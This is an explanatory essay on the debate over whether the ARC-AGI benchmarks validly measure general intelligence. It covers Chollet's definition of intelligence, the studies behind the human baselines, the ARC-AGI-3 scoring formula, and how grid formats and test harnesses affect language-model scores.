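# Is ARC-AGI a valid test of general intelligence? The dispute since 2024

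## What ARC-AGI is meant to measure, and who disputes it

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for comparing how people and machines handle problems they have not seen before. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Few people in the field knew of it until June 2024, when Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of more than $1 million for beating it. Machines have since reached high scores on all three versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the newest version in September 2026, under the more favourable of two test setups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed 85% on the previous version in December 2026. Artificial general intelligence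 (AGI) is roughly a machine's ability to learn whatever a person can. Researchers still disagree about whether such scores show AGI, or even progress towards it.

### One task, worked through

A task gives the solver a few example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid, and then a test input whose output is missing. The solver has to work out what turned the example inputs into their outputs and do the same to the test input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. Here is a made-up task, smaller than most real ones, with 0 as the empty background:

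```
             Input      Output

Example 1    2 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      2 0 0

Example 2    0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 4 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 4 0

Test         3 0 0        ?
             0 0 6
             8 0 0
```

Both examples fit the rule that each coloured cell falls to the bottom of its column. The first would also fit turning the grid upside down, but the second excludes that, because flipping the grid would leave the 4 in the middle row. In the test grid, the 8 is already at the bottom, so the 3 lands on top of it, and the 6 drops one row. The correct output therefore has the rows 0 0 0, 3 0 0 and 8 0 6. The solver must build this grid from scratch, including its height and width, and one wrong cell fails the attempt.

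ARC-AGI tasks require no schooling, but a solver does need to understand that a patch of colour is an object, that objects persist when they move, and that two objects cannot be in the same place. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) called such ideas core knowledge, a term he borrowed from developmental psychology. His list covers objects and contact between them, goals, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. He conceded that psychologists have not settled what people know from birth, and that the tasks might not capture it correctly.

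### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet designed the test around a definition. Someone who plays chess well must have learned to, so in a person chess skill is a sign of a wider ability to learn. A chess program may owe the same skill to its programmers, or to millions of practice games, and be useless at anything else. With enough data or built-in knowledge, Chollet argued, developers can "buy" skill at almost any task. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

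skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full measure averages this over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. Generalisation difficulty expresses how far a task departs from what the system, and the people who built it, had prepared for. The target is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as opposed to the use of knowledge and skills already learned.

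An ARC score is the share of grid puzzles solved, which is not the same as this quantity. Chollet tried to hold the fraction's denominator constant by giving only a handful of examples per task, requiring no knowledge beyond the core, and using puzzles that neither the solver nor its developer has seen. A developer who gets around those limits can raise the score without raising the fraction, and much of the later dispute is about whether developers have done so.

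ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, keeps some tasks secret so that they will be new to the systems it tests. Public tasks are on the internet, where anyone can study them or train a model on them. ARC Prize shows semi-private tasks only to the outside models it tests, such as commercial systems that run on their makers' servers. It uses private tasks only in the competition's offline scoring. The 2019 collection had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones.

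The series has three versions:

- ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of grid puzzles, most of which take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).
- ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but combines several rules in a task, which raises the average human solving time from about 30 seconds to about 300, by the figures of the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) in *ARC-AGI-3*.
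- ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) puts the player into turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal, and scores how few actions the player needs compared with a person.

### The June 2024 conversation

On the day the prize opened, Chollet and Knoop defended the test in an interview that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published as *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Most of the later arguments appear there in some form.

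Chollet argued that a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, is in effect a store of patterns, and that enlarging the store adds skill but no intelligence. He held that most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) reward retrieval, since even a school mathematics test requires only a finite stock of solution templates. Each ARC puzzle is new, so models have no stored solution to retrieve. They failed the puzzles, although Chollet estimated that a five-year-old would get more than half right. Knoop said he had expected scores to rise quickly, as they had on other tests, and was impressed by how little progress there had been in four years.

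One of Patel's answers was that models receive the grids as strings of digits, and that a person who got the puzzle that way would struggle too. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to flatten, and that a model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks copes with small variations of them, so reading the grids cannot be the obstacle. The fine-tuning example shows that a model can learn to handle the format, but leaves open how well a model reads it without such practice.

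Patel also argued that people vary widely on such puzzles, and that models might be lower on the same scale and improving. He pointed to a small language model with which the competitor Jack Cole had reached 35%. Chollet answered that Cole had first trained it on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles and then retrained it on each test puzzle. Without the retraining, he said, it would have scored 1 or 2%. Patel also pointed out that other benchmarks had looked hard for a few years before models saturated them, scoring so high that the tests no longer separated the best systems. Chollet replied only that time would tell.

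Patel asked Chollet whether AI would be on track for AGI if a model scored 80% within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet replied, as long as its developers had not tried to anticipate the test when training it. He considered it cheating to generate millions of puzzles in the hope that some would overlap with the hidden ones, but not to let a model write and run code. Later in the interview he said that even a solver that relied only on core knowledge would not necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be a huge milestone.

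### Two ways a score can mislead

The dispute is about what psychologists call validity, how well a score reflects the ability a test is said to measure. In 2019 Chollet himself listed as a weakness that ARC's validity was "not established", meaning that nobody had yet checked whether success on it correlates with success at anything else. He proposed large studies on people to find out.

A low score can understate an ability when something unrelated to that ability lowers it. For example, text serialization writes a grid as a line of digits. The test input above becomes 300006800, where it is no longer obvious that the 3 sits above the 8.

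A high score can overstate an ability when the solver gets the answer without using it. A program with thousands of falling puzzles in its training data might recognise the type and apply a stored solution. Or it might treat the colours as numbers and sort every column from smallest to largest. Sorting reproduces both example outputs and happens to give the right answer to the test, but it would have failed if the 8 had been above the 3.

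### The positions

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, has been the spokesman for ARC-AGI's defenders in recent years. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, he said that solvers learn a small skill from each puzzle and then have to demonstrate it. The foundation tests the puzzles on ordinary people first. Kamradt argued that if a model passes graduate examinations but fails something untrained people can do, it lacks an ability to generalise, and the examinations did not reveal that gap.

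Defenders can also point to the test's track record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the top score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0 to 5% over four years of ever larger models. It then leapt with OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models (language models that work through many intermediate steps before answering). The ARC Prize Foundation maintains that no other benchmark of the time pinpointed the arrival of reasoning models so precisely. The argument is a serious one, because scores on a test of stored knowledge should have risen steadily as models took in more text. The pattern suggests that the test responds to something other than knowledge, although o3's training had included public ARC tasks. Even so, a sharp response to one change in AI does not show that the ability the test detects is general.

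Critics of the format reply that many of the failures come from how the test is presented. If the same model does far better once somebody changes how it receives the puzzle or what it may remember, they argue, then the earlier score partly measured the setup. OpenAI made this case in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The company was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored low despite having solved open problems in mathematics, and it blamed the harness, the software around the model during the test. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but anyone can check its claim by changing the settings and running the test again.

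Other critics accept the scores but deny that they show general intelligence. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pfister and Jud argue that ARC cannot serve as a benchmark for general intelligence because a system with enough knowledge and computing power can find the answers by search. Even if any intelligent system would solve these puzzles, it does not follow that any system that solves them is intelligent.

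Chollet agrees with these critics more than the tone of the debate suggests. He wrote in 2019 that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. So neither side accepts skill at chess as evidence of intelligence, but they disagree about whether ARC is the exception Chollet designed it to be.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues distinguish performance, which is what a system outputs, from competence, which is the ability behind it. They have asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The column-sorting program would get full marks for performance and none for competence. The distinction also supports the format critics, since a model could state the right rule and still misplace a cell.

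### Did Chollet move the goalposts?

Some critics accuse Chollet of presenting ARC as a test of AGI while machines were failing it, then downplaying it once they passed. His defenders reply that passing was always necessary but not sufficient for AGI. Readers can check both claims against the dated statements.

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at human level could learn from a few demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence, and that its scope would be close to that of human thought. He called these claims "highly speculative" and warned that solvers might find unintelligent shortcuts.

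The June 2024 prize announcement, *ARC Prize* (2024), was bolder. The organisers wrote that a solution would at minimum open up a new way of programming and at most unlock "the tech tree towards AGI". One of their stated aims was to give the public an objective measure of how close AGI was. That autumn, ARC Prize described the test on its home page as "the only formal benchmark of AGI".

After o3 passed 75%, ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but wrote in the same post that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI", a point it said it had made dozens of times that year. On 6 January 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible assessment of fluid intelligence. Chollet wrote that passing it meant "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed rather little about how close a system was to human intelligence.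 Two days later ARC Prize (2025) described its purpose in terms of a gap between people and machines, which future versions would shrink towards zero. By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had made measuring the "residual gap" the overarching goal of the series, and called that gap a moving target by definition.

The texts support Chollet on whether passing the test is sufficient for AGI. None of them equates a pass with AGI, and six months before o3 he had already set his condition about training and said that a system could solve the test without being AGI. He told Patel in June 2024 that a second version was coming, and in 2019 he had proposed an interactive format that would score solvers by how much feedback they needed, so he did not invent the later versions to rescue his argument.

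The claim that passing ARC-AGI is "always necessary" for general intelligence has less support. The 2019 paper only implies it, since people can solve all the tasks and a human-level machine presumably should too. Chollet stated it explicitly only later, most strongly in his January 2025 statement, where he took failure as a sign of a near-total inability to adapt. That inference holds only if the format is fair to machines, which critics of the format deny.

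The charge is justified on the question of how close AGI is. In June 2024 the organisers presented ARC to the public as a measure of how near AGI was. Seven months later, when scores were high, Chollet said that passing the test revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence. He may well have been right the second time, and it is reasonable to think less of a test after seeing what passes it. But this was still a change, and pointing out that nobody had ever called ARC an acid test does not answer the charge.

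Because the benchmark keeps changing, no score on it can be final, and ARC Prize needs another way to tell when AGI has arrived. In December 2024 it said that this will happen when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and Kamradt repeated this the following year. The criterion is fair, though it depends on how hard the designers try. After GPT-6 Astra's result, however, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. At least the second of these is not easy for ordinary people, so an AI's failure at it would not show the kind of gap that the series set out to measure.

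## How well people do on the test

In their *day 1 update* from June 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize wrote that they wanted their home page above all to convey that ARC-AGI is easy for humans but hard for AI. They had little evidence that it was easy for humans. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people had tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. The other evidence came from *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), a New York University study in which 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, were given ten tasks each. On average the workers solved 83.8% of the tasks within three attempts.

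This is probably the study behind Chollet's remark to Patel that average humans "scored about 85". Patel doubted that Mechanical Turk workers resemble the median person. The choice of tasks was a bigger problem, because Johnson and colleagues drew their 40 tasks from the training set and left out any with more than one test input or an output grid larger than 15 by 15. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 57.5% of these 40 tasks but only 21% of the hidden ones, so a human score on them does not show how well people would do on the whole test.

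### H-ARC

The same laboratory then tested people on all 800 public tasks. For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers. Most participants received five random tasks, all from either the training set or the evaluation set, and ten to twelve people on average tried each task. Participants had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt only whether it was right. LeGris and colleagues published the data in the journal *Scientific Data* the following year.

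| Attempts | Training: average | Training: at least one person solved | Evaluation: average | Evaluation: at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% (57.6–61.5) | 96.8% | 47.8% (41.6–54.6) | 95.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% (69.7–73.7) | 98.5% | 60.2% (52.4–65.4) | 97.8% |
| 3 | 76.2% (73.3–77.2) | 98.8% | 64.2% (55.9–68.9) | 98.8% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with machine scores, because ARC Prize allows machines two attempts. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person within three attempts. The other ten may also be solvable, since few people tried each of them. On the evaluation set, 34% of participants solved every task they tried and 17% solved none.

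Wrong answers were often close. About 70% of them had the right height and width, and those differed from the solution in roughly a fifth of their cells. About one in ten wrong answers was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input. The size of the output grid made no measurable difference to people's success on the evaluation set. A second attempt raised their success there by about a quarter, compared with 7 to 9% for two language-model systems, and LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better at correcting themselves. But the comparison is uneven, because people knew their first answer was wrong, while the stronger of the two systems picked its best few answers in advance.

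The ranges in brackets allow for people who left before finishing their tasks. In the evaluation group, 242 of 946 people left early, as did 90 of 783 in the training group. LeGris and colleagues calculated the lower figure by counting every missing task as a failure, and the upper figure by counting every missing task as a success. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but it is impossible to tell from the data how many people left because the puzzles were too hard.

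The way participants were paid probably lowered the averages. Each earned $10, plus $1 for solving one randomly chosen task and describing the solution adequately, so they had little financial incentive to persist with a hard puzzle. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as what a Mechanical Turk worker will typically do at that rate of pay.

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, show how much such conditions can change the result. They gave the same 75 training tasks to two groups. Forty people recruited through a university job board, paid $30 and supervised by video call, solved about 90%. A group of 220 Mechanical Turk workers, paid $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved task, solved about 80%, even after the researchers removed 13 people who solved ten tasks or fewer. The groups differed in several ways, so we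 can't tell how much of the gap is due to pay.

H-ARC weakened Chollet's claim about the average person. The average score on the evaluation set was 64%, well short of 85%, much as Patel had suspected. But the study strengthened Chollet's claim that people can solve the tasks, because nearly every task was solved by at least one online worker with no special training. People also did better than the two language-model systems. With two attempts, people averaged 60% on the evaluation set, while the better system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 42%.

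After H-ARC, "human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could mean anything from about 60% to 98%. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) says that its system "approaches human-level performance on ARC", which is a stronger claim if human level means 98% than if it means 60%.

The averages are also relevant to the claim that a system must pass ARC to have general intelligence. The typical participant failed about a third of the evaluation tasks, and nobody doubts that people have general intelligence, so failing that many does not by itself show that a machine lacks it.

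### ARC-AGI-2 and the human 100%

When the second version launched, Kamradt promised "the same relative ease for humans" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This time ARC Prize tested people itself, bringing 407 members of the public into a conference room for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $150 each, plus $5 for every task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, with each test input counted separately. None of the recorded background factors, such as occupation or experience with mathematics, clearly predicted who did well.

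ARC Prize kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one of its test inputs, within two attempts. Its claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true because every remaining task met this standard, but 100% is not any person's score. The claim would still be true if only two of nine testers had solved each task, for an average score of 22%. ARC Prize's leaderboard put this 100% next to a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which was one person's result. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people much longer, but a reader comparing the two figures could easily conclude that they are slightly easier.

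ARC Prize also published averages. The average at launch was 60%, according to the technology site eWeek. For the tasks kept after selection, Chollet and colleagues report that people solved the test input in 66% of attempts, or 75% if every task counts equally.

Simple probability shows how little the two-person rule reveals about difficulty. Suppose nine people try a task, about the number ARC Prize reported, and each independently has the same chance p of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

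1 − (1 − p)⁹ − 9p(1 − p)⁸

A task that half of people can solve passes about 98% of the time. If only one person in five can solve it, it passes 56% of the time, and if only one in nine can, about 26%. The rule therefore removes tasks that are nearly impossible but admits some that most people fail. How many of these are in ARC-AGI-2 depends on how many were among the candidates. The selection also raises the average solve rates slightly. If a task that one person in nine can solve passes, at least two of the nine people who tried it solved it, so its recorded solve rate is at least twice the true rate.

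An average over the whole collection also hides a difference between its parts, because ARC Prize put tasks that most testers solved easily in the public training set. Commercial models are scored on the 120 semi-private tasks. Using a chart in the technical paper, critics counted an average of about 4.8 people who solved each of these tasks. If nine or more people tried each one, the average success rate was 53% or less. But Chollet and colleagues write that between two and ten people attempted each task, and wherever fewer than nine did, the true rate is higher. ARC Prize has since released its human test data, so readers can check the estimate.

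Like the H-ARC figures, these averages may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they could earn the most by skipping hard tasks. ARC Prize counted any task they viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring formula

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people at a test centre in San Francisco (the technical paper counts 486). They earned about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. Around ten people played each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed all its levels, so the 100% figure is again a result of selection. In ARC Prize's table of the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. The private games,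 which are used for official scores, are harder for both people and machines.

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the share of games it finishes but its Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one as the baseline, or the slower of the middle two. With four finishers or with five, that is the third. If this player needed h actions and the system needed a, the system's score for the level is

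S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

and a level it does not complete scores zero. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the accompanying text and ARC Prize's documentation both put the maximum at 1.15.) Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with n levels is

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

E cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed. The final score is the average over all games.

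Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. A system completes the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, then fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%, even though it completed four of the five levels with at most twice the human number of actions on each.

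Critics say this scale guarantees a human score of 100%, and arithmetically they are right. People who fail a level are excluded from its baseline, and a different person may set the baseline for each level. If four out of ten players complete the last level, the one with the third-fewest actions sets the baseline, and seven of the ten either failed or needed more actions. The announcement in March 2026 that humans solve 100% of the games while AI scores below 1% used two different measures. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people had finished, and the AI figure was an efficiency score with a squared penalty.

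ARC Prize uses squaring to penalise blind trial and error. Without it, a system that took twice as many actions as the baseline player would still get half marks. The first levels count for less because players sometimes pass them by chance. The original baseline was the second-best player on each level, which was stricter than the current one. ARC Prize dropped it after noticing that in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route. At the same time, it raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer lower the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

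These reasons justify a demanding scale, but interpreting it still requires an ordinary person's score. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI's own model looks better compared with 48% than with 100%, but others can repeat the calculation because ARC Prize has published the replays. Even by this estimate, the systems that scored below 1% in March 2026 were far behind the average tester.

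### Which people to compare with

If some people can solve a task without training and no machine can, machines lack something those people have, even if many other people fail. H-ARC's 790 solved tasks and the two-person rule are good evidence for this kind of claim. ARC Prize's claim of a "residual gap" is of this kind, so it needs no stronger evidence.

Comparing AI with ordinary people requires people's average score on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, that average is about 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, the figures range from 53% or less to 75%, depending on which tasks are counted and how the scores are averaged. OpenAI estimates an average of 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games. The people tested were paid American volunteers or online workers, and their motivation varied. On the first two versions, AI systems passed such averages well before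 they came near the human scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

A panel's combined result is a poor standard for judging a single model. If ten people each solve half the tasks and their failures are independent, all ten will fail on only about one task in a thousand. The comparable figure for models would be the share of tasks that at least one of ten different models solves.

Anyone who claims that a model matches a very able person needs that person's score on the whole test. ARC-AGI-1 has such scores from the two early testers, who got 97% and 98%. In the later studies, each participant saw only part of the test, on average about 33 test inputs in ARC-AGI-2 and nine games per session in ARC-AGI-3.

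## Whether text grids and test software handicap language models

Patel objected that models receive the puzzles as strings of digits, and Chollet answered that the grids are small and easy to flatten into text. Researchers have since tested that answer. A similar disagreement arose over ARC-AGI-3, where the software around the model determines how much of a game's history is available to the model.

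### What happens to a grid in text

Here are a vertical and a horizontal line, first as grids and then as text, row by row:

```
Vertical line        Horizontal line

0 0 4 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 4 0 0 0          0 4 4 4 0 0
0 0 4 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 0

004000004000004000   000000044400000000
```

A person looking at the grids sees the same object turned on its side. In the text, the 4s of the horizontal line are still together, but five 0s separate each 4 of the vertical line from the next. In a grid w cells wide, the cell to the right is one place further along the text, and the cell below is w places further. Since w can vary between grids, even within a task, the cell below is not always the same distance away in the text. Line breaks or brackets between the rows help, but the model still has to reassemble every column, and every object taller than one row, from scattered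 digits.

Xu and colleagues argued in 2023 that presenting grids as text affects how well language models do. GPT-4 did better on single-row puzzles, where neighbouring cells stay next to each other in the text, than on two-dimensional ones. But single-row puzzles may also be easier in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

### Larger grids, lower scores

In December 2024 Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted 400 public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3's limit was roughly 4,096. He found that human success in the H-ARC data did not depend on size. If large tasks required harder reasoning, people should have found them harder too.

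He then enlarged tasks by duplicating every row and column, which turns each cell into a block of four but leaves the rule essentially the same. Of 39 tasks that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had solved on the first try, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged.

Some of that drop is chance, because a model may fail a task today that it solved yesterday. ARC Prize had recorded 57 tasks as solved by o1-mini, and on a repeat at normal size the model solved 39 of them (68%). At that rate it would have solved about 27 of the 39 enlarged tasks, and it should have done better because it had already solved these 39 twice at normal size. Chance therefore explains less than half of the drop.

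The experiment is good evidence that grid size itself lowers scores, but it can't show that the cause is "perception, not reasoning". Larger grids are also harder to write. The biggest outputs take up to 1,800 tokens (the short units in which models read and write text), and a single mistake fails the attempt. Bober-Irizar found several cases where o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. Longer inputs might also make reasoning less reliable.

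His analysis also offers another explanation for o3's sudden leap on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC-AGI's defenders cite as proof that the test detected something new. Most tasks cluster around 1,024 cells. When a model's limit rises from 512 to 4,096 cells, most tasks fall within it, so the model's score can jump even if it has become only slightly better at finding rules. He had no access to o3 and could not run the doubling test on it, so it is unclear how much of the leap this effect explains.

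The usual reply is that a general intelligence should cope with an awkward format. Bober-Irizar raised this himself, alongside a comparison he had heard at a conference, that giving grids to a language model is like asking people to reason in four dimensions. The reply is sound about AGI, since a system that loses track when a puzzle doubles in size has a real limitation. But Chollet inferred from models' failures on ARC that they can hardly adapt, and this does not follow, because the models may have misread the puzzles.

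### Separating perception from reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure the two abilities separately. In the first stage, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others, so its descriptions cannot contain hints about the rule. In the second stage, a model receives the images and the descriptions and solves the puzzle. The researchers compared the results with those of the same model given only the images. They also read samples of the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong.

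| Puzzles | Model | Solved, images alone | Solved, with descriptions | Perception errors, images alone | Perception errors, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | 39 of 44 | 24 of 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 32 of 38 | 13 of 27 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% | 32 of 38 | 25 of 32 |

Mini-ARC is a smaller version of ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the task is to identify which drawings share a concept, and in ACRE, it is to identify which objects activate a board. Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of the failures to perception. In a further test on ACRE, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5% of the tasks when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, close to the 93% GPT-4o scored alone.

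The 80% figure probably overstates what better perception would achieve. Each failure counts only under its first error, so when the model misreads an image, any reasoning error that would have followed is not counted. On the Mini-ARC sample, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the model solved only seven more puzzles. Even with descriptions, it failed about four in five Mini-ARC tasks.

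The study is also weak evidence about official ARC scores, because Wang and colleagues used other puzzles and presented them as images. ARC Prize's standard tests present the grid puzzles as text, and a model that misreads images may still read digits correctly.

### Models do worse with pictures

Melanie Mitchell's group found that three reasoning models solved far fewer puzzles when they saw the grids as images, as people do, than when they received them as text. This suggests that text is not the main handicap. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format that are simpler than ARC's own and each centre on one concept, such as inside and outside. With medium reasoning effort and no code tools, o3 solved 77.1% from text but 5.6% from images.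 Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 60.2% to 5.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0% to 4.2%. People working from images solved 73%, counting only their first attempts.

The models often got the size of the grid wrong when they worked from images. When o3 could write and run Python code, its score from images rose to 29.2%, probably because it used image-processing software to read the grid. Python did not help it when the grids were given as text.

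Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. Judging from the published shares, o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the puzzles when it worked from images without tools, but got only 5.6% of the grids right. From text, it stated the intended rule for about 55%. Working from images therefore reduced its grid accuracy much more than its ability to find the rules.

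Text gives these models a large advantage over pictures, the other format they could use, and is a handicap only compared with how people see a grid. Part of that advantage comes from clues that people do not get. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude instead sorted the rarest colours by their number codes and chose the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but the codes are arbitrary labels, and nobody looking at the coloured grid would see an order in them. In another puzzle, which requires removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code. Its rule also fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

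For correct grids, the rules break down as follows (o3 with text, medium effort and no tools):

| Rule | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 68.4% | 91.1% |
| Fits the examples, but unintended | 22.4% | 3.9% |
| Incorrect | 9.2% | 5.0% |

The human column excludes the 19% of rules that the researchers could not classify. Labelling the rules also required judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. Still, the difference is large, so a text score can overstate how well a model grasps the intended concepts as well as understate its reasoning. People might use the same numerical shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this.

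In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the grids with symbols such as ! and &. The new format is equivalent to the standard one and still presents each grid as a one-dimensional string of text, but GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2's. The researchers suspect that training on ARC tasks has made the model dependent on the usual digits.

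Text and images may fail in different ways. In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) encoded the same grids in four text formats and five image sizes, and tested mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. Structured text gave the model exact coordinates, while images conveyed shapes better. Its answers came closest to the solution when it had both. The study covered only five tasks, but it suggests that neither format alone shows what a model can do.

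*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) uses no language. It treats each task as translating one image into another, using a network designed for images that trains briefly on the task's examples before answering. Wang and colleagues cite its large gains as a sign that the usual text format makes tasks harder for solvers. But the network was built specifically for ARC, so its success shows that an image-based approach can work without measuring how much worse a general language model performs because it reads grids as digits.

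### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

Each screen in the ARC-AGI-3 games is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which is as many cells as the largest whole tasks that o3 could handle in Bober-Irizar's analysis. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers made the games turn-based so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning rather than perception. But players have to discover the rules by experiment, so they must also remember what earlier experiments showed.

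OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol in two ways. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. One screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens, fewer than many games require.

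OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The model still received the screens as text, so most of the gain was unrelated to how it read the grids. OpenAI did not publish the effect of each setting separately.

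ARC Prize chose a plain harness, the same minimal interface for every model, so that differences in score would come from the models and not from each company's engineering. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a further argument, that the test should measure the intelligence of the AI and not that of the people who built software around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That is a strong argument against harnesses tailored to particular games, but it doesn't apply to letting a model remember its own thoughts, which gives it no information about any game.

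ARC Prize's own testing policy also supports OpenAI's position. Under that policy, ARC Prize tries to give people and machines exactly the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information. Human players remembered why they had made their previous moves, so discarding the model's reasoning put it at a disadvantage to them.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions and promised to report both from then on. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker designed, including preserved reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

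| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

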